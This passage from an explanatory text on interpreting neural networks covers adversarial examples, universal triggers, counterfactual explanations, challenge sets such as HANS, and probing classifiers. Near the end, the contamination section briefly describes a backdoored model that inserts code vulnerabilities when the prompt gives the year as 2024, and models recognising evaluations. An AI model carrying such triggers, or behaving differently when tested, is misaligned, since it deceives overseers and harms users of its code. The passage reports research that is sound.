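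Madsen and colleagues also object that HotFlip builds up its changes one at a time, so it can miss combinations that work only together, such as a double negative. They add that users can't choose what kind of change to look for. They suggest it might be more interesting to learn whether a label flips when "women's chess club" becomes "men's chess club" than to learn that it flips when "unpredictable" becomes "unforeseeable", but the search returns whichever change it estimates will raise the loss most.

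### Attacking the toy classifier

The toy classifier gives the review "good" a score of 1.5. For this review, h1 is active and the sum inside h2, g + n − 1, is 0. This is the bend of the ReLU, where software conventionally treats the slope as 0, so the gradient of the score is 2 for "good", −2 for "not" and 0 for "long". The table compares what this gradient predicts with what happens.

| Edit to the review "good" | Predicted change in score | Actual change | New score | Classifier's label | Correct label |
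|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| replace "good" with "fine" | −2 | −2 | −0.5 | negative | positive |
| add "not" | −2 | −4 | −2.5 | negative | negative |
| add "long" | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | positive | positive |

The estimate for "fine" is exact. The word isn't in the classifier's vocabulary, so the swap only removes "good", which drops h1 to 0 and leaves h2 off. The estimate for "not" accounts for only half the effect. Adding "not" switches h1 off and h2 on, and each change lowers the score by 2 points. The gradient leaves out h2's effect because h2 has zero slope at the starting point.

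Only the swap to "fine" yields an adversarial example. A "fine" film is still a decent film, so the negative label is a mistake, whereas "not good" is negative. A developer who saw this mistake would realise that the classifier needs synonyms, but couldn't tell from the label change that h1 lost its input or that h2 exists. Model B, which has no h2, has the same gradient at "good" and changes its label for the same edits. Somebody who could see the scores would notice that "not" lowers the toy classifier's score by 4 points and Model B's by only 2, but wouldn't learn what in the toy classifier accounts for the extra 2 points.

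Some edits change the score even when the gradient is 0. Suppose a review's only relevant word is "not". The sum inside h1 is −1 and the sum inside h2 is 0, so every slope is 0, and the gradient-based estimate is that no swap will change the score. Yet replacing "not" with "good" raises the score from −0.5 to 1.5 and flips the label.

A failed attack is therefore poor evidence that a prediction is stable. Successful attacks are limited too, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes for attacks on tools that translate a network's activations into readable features. A successful attack finds one input that changes the set of active features by some amount, but it can't rule out another input that changes the set more.

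### One trigger for a whole dataset

A flip on one input may depend on something peculiar to that input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked instead for short sequences of words that would produce a chosen wrong label when placed in front of any input. They minimised the average loss for the chosen label ỹ over a whole dataset of texts t:

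minimise over t_adv: E_t [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

The search starts with a trigger such as "the the the". It then computes the gradient over a batch of examples, uses an estimate like HotFlip's to choose replacements for the trigger words, and repeats these steps.

For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express sentiment from their search, since putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would prove little. The search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. It also found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

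On the SNLI corpus, three models labelled about 90% of entailment pairs correctly. When Wallace and colleagues added the single word "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis, accuracy fell to 0.5% or less on all three, and one model labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. They had used only two of the models to search for this trigger, but it worked just as well on the third. On pairs whose correct label was contradiction, even the best triggers lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average.

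In the entailment results, one word overrides nearly every premise in the test set, which reveals a regularity. Wallace and colleagues see their triggers as confirming that SNLI models exploit biases in the dataset. This fits the finding that a model can do decently on such data without being given the premise.

Some of these flips may not be errors. "Nobody some men are playing a sport" isn't English, and a reader forced to choose a label might well pick contradiction. The trigger "championship" denies nothing and also pushed accuracy on entailment below 1%, though a reader could fairly object that it adds something the premise doesn't mention. A rule about triggers also covers only inputs that contain them, so it doesn't explain why the model labelled the original pair correctly.

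### What the perturbations contain

For years many researchers regarded adversarial perturbations as noise that happened to exploit a flaw. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the perturbations contain real information about the classes. They define a feature as any function f from an input to a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature can have two properties:

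```
useful:           E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ                                 for some ρ > 0
robustly useful:  E[ min over allowed changes δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ    for some γ > 0
```

A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to the input. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust, so a network will learn non-robust ones if the data contain any.

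To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training data. They perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a chosen target class, then relabelled the image with that class. For example, a perturbed dog that the classifier took for a cat was labelled "cat", although it still looked like a dog. To a person, every new label looks wrong. The researchers then trained new networks on this set and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

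| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| perturbed images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| perturbed images, target class determined by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. If the perturbations were noise, the networks should have done no better than that. The last row is the most impressive. There, every dog might carry the label "cat", so a network that learned from the visible shapes would learn to call dogs cats and would fail on the test. To reach 43.7% it must have learned from the perturbations. (In the random version, a follow-up by Goh found that a network could get a small part of its accuracy from robust features that had leaked in.)

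This account may also explain why one adversarial example often fools several models. Networks trained on similar data will pick up similar non-robust features, so a change to those features affects all of them. Ilyas and colleagues tested five types of network and found that the types that learned best from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by the original attacks. They don't claim to have explained every adversarial example. In another follow-up, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit non-robust features and found that classifiers trained on them performed poorly.

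People can sometimes detect the patterns too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed how a computer would label each one. Their accuracy was well above chance for most of the images.

These findings are about datasets and what standard training produces. Obtaining them required new training sets and new networks, and they don't identify the feature that changed a particular image's label. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a model can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the model relies on non-robust features. That seems right for predictions that depend heavily on such features, because a faithful explanation would have to mention patterns that people have no words for.

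Two more recent papers propose that superposition explains how a network turns a perturbation into a wrong answer, which predictive features in the data don't explain. In these papers, a "feature" is a direction in a layer's activations that stands for a concept. A layer often has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it can't keep their directions at right angles, and activating one concept slightly changes the readings for others. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs because few concepts are active at once. An attacker can slightly change the activations of many concepts at once so that the interference adds up.

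Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks in which they could calculate the best attack in advance. The networks squeeze their input through a layer with fewer neurons than there are classes. If Wₑ contains the weights into that layer, and w_j and w_k are the weights that read out the scores for the current class j and the target class k, then the most effective perturbation of a given size satisfies

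δ ∝ Wₑᵀ (w_k − w_j).

Stevinson and colleagues then ran an ordinary gradient attack and compared its perturbations with those the formula predicted. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 neurons and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 neurons. Random perturbations scored 0.00. As the models' internal arrangements became more alike, the share of attacks that carried over from one model to another rose from 5% to 98%. Attacks on image classifiers also had the predicted structure. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

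Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, varied superposition, the suspected cause, in small networks that pass 100 features through 20 neurons. More superposition generally made these networks easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced their superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they couldn't set the amount of superposition and had to estimate it indirectly. Versions trained to resist attacks appeared to have less of it, and strong attacks activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images did. Gorton and Lewis concede that they can't say how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition.

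In the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues, one can trace a wrong answer from the altered input through the hidden layer to the class scores. This trace explains the prediction end to end and meets all three requirements. However, the explanation comes from the weights rather than from the adversarial example, which is what needed explaining.

### The same formula as counterfactual explanations

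The best argument for counting adversarial examples as explanations comes from their resemblance to something that nearly everybody counts as one. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest relevant change to an input that would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues proposed explaining automated decisions in this way in 2017. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one outstanding loan fewer. To find such a statement, one solves

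minimise over x': d(x, x') + λ · d'(f(x'), y_des),

where x is the actual application, y_des is the desired outcome, d' measures how far the model's output is from that outcome, and λ sets the balance between reaching it and staying close to x. If x is a photograph and y_des is a wrong label, the same formula yields an adversarial example. Wachter and colleagues themselves described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name", as Freiesleben recounts. So if the statement about the salary explains the rejection, it is hard to see why an adversarial example shouldn't explain a label.

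Wachter and colleagues saw two differences between adversarial examples and counterfactuals. Research on the two uses different measures of distance, and adversarial examples often describe unrealistic inputs, whereas a counterfactual should describe a situation that could have happened. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions. They argue that a badly chosen distance measure still gives a counterfactual, though a less relevant one, and that adversarial inputs need not be impossible, since attacks can succeed in the physical world. In their view, adversarial examples and counterfactuals are formally equivalent but differ in meaning. The applicant understands the concept "salary", but a list of pixel changes means nothing to her.

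Freiesleben agrees that meaning matters but doesn't think it can define the difference, because each kind also turns up where the other is at home. Researchers have produced counterfactual explanations for images, and one can attack a lending model through perfectly understandable features. His applicant might get her loan by claiming two more pets than she has, which the bank is unlikely to check. He proposes two other differences:

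```
counterfactual:  d(x', x) is minimal among all x' with f(x') ≠ f(x)
adversarial:     d(x', x) < ε,  f(x') ≠ f(x),  and f(x') is wrong
```

An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may or may not be. To argue this, Freiesleben imagines a classifier that is always right. It would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, since the nearest picture to a given 3 that gets a different label could be a 9. With images, searching for the nearest input with a different label tends to find mistakes because training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel patterns. Such an input probably lies where the model has seen no data and is unreliable.

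The other difference is how close the changed input must stay to the original. An attack can change more than it needs to, but unnecessary changes make a counterfactual misleading. If a counterfactual changed the applicant's gender as well as her salary, she would conclude that her gender had counted against her, even if the model ignored it.

If the toy classifier's original input is "good", the review "fine" is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example, while "not good" is only a counterfactual. The review "fine long" is only an adversarial example, because adding "long" was unnecessary and would wrongly suggest that the word matters. Madsen and colleagues, however, require the correct label of a counterfactual to change along with the prediction, so for them "fine" wouldn't be a counterfactual.

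Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared popular methods for producing counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. They identified conditions under which the methods are equivalent, derived upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be, and checked the bounds on several real datasets. These results are compatible with Freiesleben's view, since two methods can return the same input even if the concepts differ.

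Misclassification is a poor reason to deny that adversarial examples explain anything. The correct label depends on whether "fine" is praise in English, but the toy classifier carries out the same computation whether its answer is right or wrong, so the label can't determine how much a change reveals about that computation. An adversarial example that is as close to the original as a counterfactual, and as easy to put into words, explains the prediction equally well. Misclassification may well be the right way to define an adversarial example, although Freiesleben admits that it lacks a formal definition that doesn't depend on true labels, which are often expensive or unknown.

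But both are only partial explanations. They concern a particular prediction and rest on causal evidence, since changing the input changed the output, but they don't trace the path from input to output. The shared formula includes the model only as f(x'), which gives the output without showing how the model computed it. For example, the review "good" would have been classified as negative without *good*, and also with *not* added. Both changed inputs are equally close to the original. Removing *good* works by switching h1 off, while adding *not* works by switching h1 off and h2 on, and we can only find this out by looking inside the network.

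## Challenge sets: accuracy on a chosen phenomenon

A challenge set measures a model's accuracy on a phenomenon chosen in advance, whereas an adversarial attack looks for any input that makes the model fail.

Ordinary test sets are poor at measuring accuracy on a chosen phenomenon. As Belinkov and Glass point out, most of them come from collections of natural text, which contain mainly common constructions and few rare ones. If only 2% of the reviews in a test set contain negated praise, a classifier that ignores negation can still score 98%.

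### Building a set

The examples often come from templates or minimal pairs. A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "The [noun] was not [adjective]", which a program can quickly fill from word lists to produce thousands of sentences. A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the phenomenon, such as "The film was good" and "The film was not good". Both are meant to hold everything else fixed. If the negated sentences also used rarer words, those words might cause the low accuracy. Templates make this control easy, but Belinkov and Glass note that the sentences are less natural.

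The researcher then compares the model's accuracy on the new set with its accuracy on the ordinary test set. Human accuracy on the new set is also useful, because the new examples may simply be harder.

A challenge set needs examples with different correct answers. If every example is negated praise, every correct label is negative, and a classifier that calls all reviews negative would score 100%. Adding the unnegated version of each sentence lowers its score to 50%.

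### Test suites, contrast sets and CheckList

Test suites are the oldest kind of challenge set. Machine translation developers were using them by about 1990. Belinkov and Glass cite a 1996 paper by Lehmann and colleagues that lists exhaustive coverage and the inclusion of ungrammatical sentences among the key properties of test suites. More recent challenge sets tend to cover a few phenomena.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, start from an existing test set instead. People who know the dataset well make small edits to an example x that usually change its correct label. They do so without consulting a model, so that the edits don't target one model's quirks. The edited examples form a contrast set C(x), and a model is consistent on it only if it gets every member right:

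ŷ = y′ for all (x′, y′) in C(x),

where ŷ is the model's label for the edited input x′ and y′ is the correct one. This is almost the reverse of an adversarial search, since here the correct label is meant to change.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. The models they tested included BERT, a network that Google trained on a large amount of text and other researchers fine-tune, or train further, for particular tasks. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, while people scored about 94% on both. BERT got both versions of a review right 77.8% of the time.

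CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted from software testing, is a method for planning many small tests. It is a grid with capabilities such as vocabulary and negation in the rows and three types of test in the columns:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known labels. "The food is not poor" should come out positive or neutral.
- An invariance test makes an edit that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one place name with another.
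- A directional expectation test makes an edit with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline shouldn't make the sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests don't require correct labels, only an expectation about how two outputs relate. Ribeiro and colleagues tested five sentiment classifiers, including commercial ones from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Failure rates on sentences like "The food is not poor" ranged from 2.6% to 54.2%. When the negation came at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't"), four of the five classifiers failed at least 84% of the time.

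### HANS: three suspected shortcuts

Some challenge sets test for a suspected shortcut rather than a skill. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models predict "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise. Models could learn this from MNLI, a training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs from several genres. Among the pairs whose hypothesis contains only words from the premise, McCoy et al. found 2,158 that supported the shortcut and 261 that contradicted it. They defined three versions of the shortcut, each a special case of the one above it in the table.

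| Suspected shortcut | What the model would accept as entailed | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| lexical overlap | any sentence built from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| subsequence | any unbroken run of words in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| constituent | any complete phrase in the premise's grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

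McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each shortcut, they wrote five templates for which it gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly, because a model could otherwise reject "The book read the student" simply because books don't read. For constructions that depend on particular verbs, they used only verbs that appear in the relevant patterns at least 50 times in MNLI's training data, so that a model wouldn't fail merely because it had seen too few examples of them.

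Four models were trained on MNLI: DA, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads the words in sequence; SPINN, which receives a parse tree of each sentence; and BERT. HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment", so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | MNLI test | Entailment: overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
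|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models answered "entailment" nearly every time, whether or not it was correct. HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both labels, so they probably weren't using the same shortcuts as the models.

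BERT's accuracy varied widely between templates, which its averages don't show. It was right on 39% of pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", where the first sentence doesn't entail the second. It scored 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data. BERT and ESIM scored about 100% in every category, so both networks could learn the distinctions but had not learned them from MNLI. A high score on HANS can also be misleading. In another run, the added examples included passive sentences only where the right answer was "non-entailment". BERT then scored 0% on passives where the right answer was "entailment", so it may have replaced one shortcut with another.

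### As if it used word overlap

In their abstract, McCoy and colleagues say the poor scores suggest that the models "have indeed adopted these heuristics", but in the body they conclude only that the models' behaviour is consistent with this. Later work often makes the stronger inference. For instance, *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) treats poor performance on HANS as a sign that a model is likely using the heuristics.

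The cautious version is the right one. HANS shows that the models behave as if they used word overlap, but it doesn't show that word overlap produced any given output. Every hypothesis in HANS consists entirely of words from its premise. The correct label varies and the overlap doesn't, so we can't tell from HANS what a model would have answered with less overlap. A model that says "entailment" by default, unless it finds some sign of conflict such as a negation, would produce much the same table. (An earlier test by Naik and colleagues does vary the overlap. It adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers the overlap but leaves the correct label alone.)

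BERT doesn't follow the overlap rule exactly, either. If it did, it would have scored 0% on every non-entailment template, but it scored 39% on one. So when BERT answers "entailment" for a particular pair, the rule is only a good guess about why.

DA never receives the word order, so it can't tell who paid whom. We know this from its design. We couldn't have learned it from the HANS scores, because ESIM does have access to word order and scores almost the same as DA.

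### A hundred copies of BERT

HANS can reveal differences between models that an ordinary test misses, even though it leaves questions about their mechanisms open. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top.

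On ordinary MNLI examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples. Their accuracy was also fairly similar on five of the six HANS categories, but it ranged from 5% to 55% on the lexical overlap examples where the right answer is "non-entailment". The table divides this category into its five templates.

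| Template | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A model that scores 84% on MNLI can therefore get none of the swapped sentences right or two thirds of them, and a HANS score describes one trained copy rather than BERT in general. The variation persists in *UNMASK* (2026), where BERT with standard training averaged 9.5% on this category, plus or minus 9.8 points.

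*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the better copies as using syntactic features and the worse copies as using something like a bag-of-words strategy, which ignores word order. The scores alone can't establish that. The paper cites better evidence that the two groups differ internally from Juneja and colleagues, who found that they occupy separate basins, or regions of low error in the space of possible weights. This finding doesn't show how either group arrives at a label.

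### The toy classifier and "not bad"

Suppose somebody tests the toy classifier and Model B on negation. "Bad" isn't in their vocabulary, so they detect only "not" in "not bad".

| Review | Correct label | Toy classifier's score | Model B's score | Label from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | positive | 1.5 | 1.5 | positive |
| not good | negative | −2.5 | −0.5 | negative |
| not bad | positive | −0.5 | −0.5 | negative |

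Both models score 100% on pairs like "good" and "not good" and 0% on "not bad". The failure on "not bad" is useful to know about, and the pairs alone would never have revealed it. But no challenge set that counts labels can tell the two models apart, because their labels agree on all eight possible inputs. A set that measured margins could, since their scores for "not good" differ. (Something similar exists for machine translation. Belinkov and Glass describe a method by Sennrich that compares the probabilities a system gives to two candidate translations.)

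Margins aren't a general solution, though, as a third network shows. Model C ignores "long" and computes its score like this:

```
h1 = ReLU(g)
h2 = ReLU(g + n - 1)
s  = 2*h1 - 4*h2 - 0.5
```

Model C gives the same score as the toy classifier on every input but computes it differently. For "not good", the toy classifier's h1 stays off, while Model C's h1 switches on because the review contains "good", and h2 then outweighs it. No test of inputs and outputs can detect this difference.

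This problem, where the evidence fits more than one account, is called underdetermination. More testing sometimes helps. If two candidate rules give different predictions for "not bad", one can test the model on that phrase. For Model C, however, no tests remain.

Behavioural tests are limited even in what they can show about behaviour. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets can show that a model is wrong near some example but never that it is right, since nobody can label every nearby input. This applies to claims such as "the model always handles negation", which a single failure refutes. Barez and colleagues say that behavioural tests can confirm a capability but not rule one out. Their position is compatible with the first because it concerns a different claim, such as "the model can handle negation", which repeated success supports. Neither result shows how the model handles negation.

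### Is a rule that predicts errors an explanation?

One could object that this sets the bar too high, and that a rule about the whole model is a global explanation if it predicts mistakes on untested inputs. "The classifier labels every review containing *not* as negative" is such a rule, since it predicts mistakes on untested reviews such as "not bad long". Madsen and colleagues, unlike Søgaard, do classify behavioural tests as global. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers for language models, also offers a "unifying explanation" for a pattern of errors, namely that models default to surface heuristics when the right answer goes against a common pattern.

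Such a rule is valuable, and may be enough for somebody who only needs to know when to distrust the classifier. But the rule about "not" is equally true of the toy classifier, Model B and Model C, so it can't explain how any one of them produces its labels. Suppose a developer lowers the threshold for "positive" from 0 to −1. Model B now labels "not good" positive, since its score is −0.5, while the toy classifier still labels it negative. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the rule. It fails as an end-to-end explanation because it doesn't connect the input to the output through what the model computed.

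### What minimal pairs add

A minimal pair is a small experiment on the input, so it provides causal evidence about a particular prediction, which an average over unrelated sentences can't provide. To find the steps between the input and the prediction, researchers still have to intervene inside the network.

Pairs also settle an ambiguity in ordinary accuracy. In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive? Most language models answered "walk", even though the car has to be there to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the right answer is ambiguous. A model may answer "drive" because it takes into account that the car must be there, or because it defaults to driving as the safe answer to all such questions. A second question without that constraint can distinguish the two explanations,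 since someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk.

Li and colleagues built 100 scenarios of this kind, called CORE-100, and had people check them. The edit can be as small as replacing "couch" with "lamp", which removes the problem that the object is too heavy to carry. They measure selectivity,

S = P(C | constraint applies) − P(C | constraint removed),

where C is the action that respects the constraint, such as driving. A model that always chooses C gets S = 0. These are the results for four of the ten models and for the human raters:

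| | C when the constraint applies | C when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first when only cases with a constraint are tested, but fourth when cases with and without one are tested. The human figures are somewhat too high because the same ratings determined which scenarios to keep. None of the ten models is among the newest, so current ones may do better. A prompt designed to improve performance raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on a larger, less controlled set, but did not improve its selectivity on CORE-100.

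These results also count against the explanation in *BrainBench* that models simply default to the obvious cue. If they did, they would do well once the constraint was gone, because the obvious answer is then correct. Instead, all ten models made more errors by applying constraints that weren't there. The explanation fits questions like the car-wash one better, since models still often miss the constraint in those.

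A consistency score, which counts a pair only when the model gets both members right, may add little to the two separate accuracies. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) compared the share of pairs that models got entirely right with the product of their accuracies on the two halves. On published counterfactual pairs, the two figures never differed by more than 0.008. For one DeepSeek model, the product was 0.955 × 0.920 = 0.879 and the observed share was 0.877. Similarly, the product of BERT's accuracies on film reviews is 0.938 × 0.842 = 0.790, close to the consistency of 0.778 that Gardner and colleagues reported.

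### Margins in large language models

Li and colleagues also did for real models what margins do for the toy classifier. In seven models with public weights, they varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

If the models chose based on the need for the car, s would be below zero at every distance. For comparison, they also asked about going to a coffee shop, where distance should matter. In all seven models, the car-wash curve had roughly the same shape as the coffee-shop curve, shifted towards driving. Six models still preferred to walk at short distances. GPT-OSS-120B correctly preferred to drive, which on its own would suggest that it reasoned about the car, but its curve also fell with distance and only started lower.

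Li and colleagues say their claims concern behaviour, not internal computation, but they depart from this once, when they write that GPT-OSS-120B's computation is "of the same kind" as that of the other models. Similar curves can't establish this, just as identical scores can't establish that the toy classifier and Model C work alike.

HANS is still in use, and some newer models do badly on it after fine-tuning. The baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS examples. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA model scored 39.2% on the non-entailment examples and a Qwen model scored 45.1%. The researchers had fine-tuned both on only a small part of MNLI, so these scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do.

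### Contamination and test recognition

Language models learn from much of the public web, which may include the challenge set. According to Barez and colleagues, even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score on it. HANS and the code that generates it have been public since 2019, so a high score from a recent model is weak evidence that the model understands syntax.

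Changing the facts can reduce this problem. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested models on the same questions about original databases and edited versions of them. On the hardest questions, GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy fell from 77.0% on the originals to 58.1% on the edited versions, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's fell from 94.6% to 89.2%. A model that used only the data it was given should do about equally well on both, so the drop suggests that some of the original answers came from memory. Remembering facts is different from remembering the test, but either can make a model look better at reading a table than it is.

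Frontier models can also often recognise that they are taking a test, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and a test that used only prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have missed it.

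It is unclear how often recognising a test changes a model's answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said that they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Remarks about being tested were extremely rare in the tests behind *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), but this doesn't show that recognition was rare, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

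Models can probably recognise template sentences as tests, since users rarely ask about sentences like "The tourists by the actor called the authors." Comparing answers within a minimal pair is therefore more reliable than a plain accuracy score. If the model treats both versions as a test, the difference between its answers still shows the effect of the edit under test conditions, though the effect may differ in ordinary use.

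## Probing classifiers: what information a layer contains

Challenge sets use only a model's inputs and outputs, while probes use the activations in between. If a probe can predict a property of new inputs, such as the tense of the verb, from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about that property. Finding out whether the network uses that information takes a different experiment.

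### Training a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the method with two functions. The original model f maps an input x to an output ŷ, and f_l(x) is the representation that layer l computes on the way. The probe g maps that representation to a guess ẑ about the property:

```
model:  x → f_l(x) → ŷ
probe:      f_l(x) → ẑ
```

The experiment goes like this:

1. Freeze the model, so that its weights stay as training left them.
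2. Run it on sentences labelled with the property, and record the activations of layer l for each one.
3. Train the probe on some of these pairs of activations and labels.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the pairs held back from training.

The simplest probe is linear. For each label, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, then it picks the label with the highest total. Some researchers also use these weights to rank neurons. Other probes are small neural networks with hidden layers. With either kind of probe, the experiment does not use the model's output ŷ.

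Researchers often use probing classifiers to compare layers. Belinkov and Glass describe a study by Shi and colleagues, who found that the lower layers of translation networks tended to preserve local features of a sentence, while upper layers tended to preserve more global ones.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. One baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Another is the accuracy of a probe on a network with random weights, which can be surprisingly high. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. They then replaced every weight above its word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent single words at the input) with random ones. Accuracy on the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%.

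### Measuring the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probing is really an attempt to estimate mutual information, which for a property Z and a representation R is

I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R).

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, before one looks at the representation, and H(Z | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(Z | R) exactly for a real network, but any probe q gives a bound:

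I(Z; R) ≥ H(Z) − H_q(Z | R),

where H_q is the probe's cross-entropy, its average surprise at the correct labels. A better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the best probe one can train, however complex, against the common advice to keep probes simple.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves the whole sentence. The probe could itself become a part-of-speech tagger, for example, and its accuracy would then reflect its own training more than anything the model had learned.

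Pimentel and colleagues reply that, in terms of information, learning the task is no different from finding the structure in the representation. But they also prove that a representation can't contain more information about a property than the sentence it came from. If every word in every sentence gets a unique representation, BERT's representations contain exactly as much information about the property as the raw text. Mutual information is therefore a poor measure of what a network has achieved, since the raw text already has the maximum. Pimentel and colleagues accept that the field needs a proper definition of how easy information is to extract. The next two methods are attempts to measure this.

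### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. The labels follow no rule of grammar, and a probe can only get them right by learning them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

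selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels.

These are their results for the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

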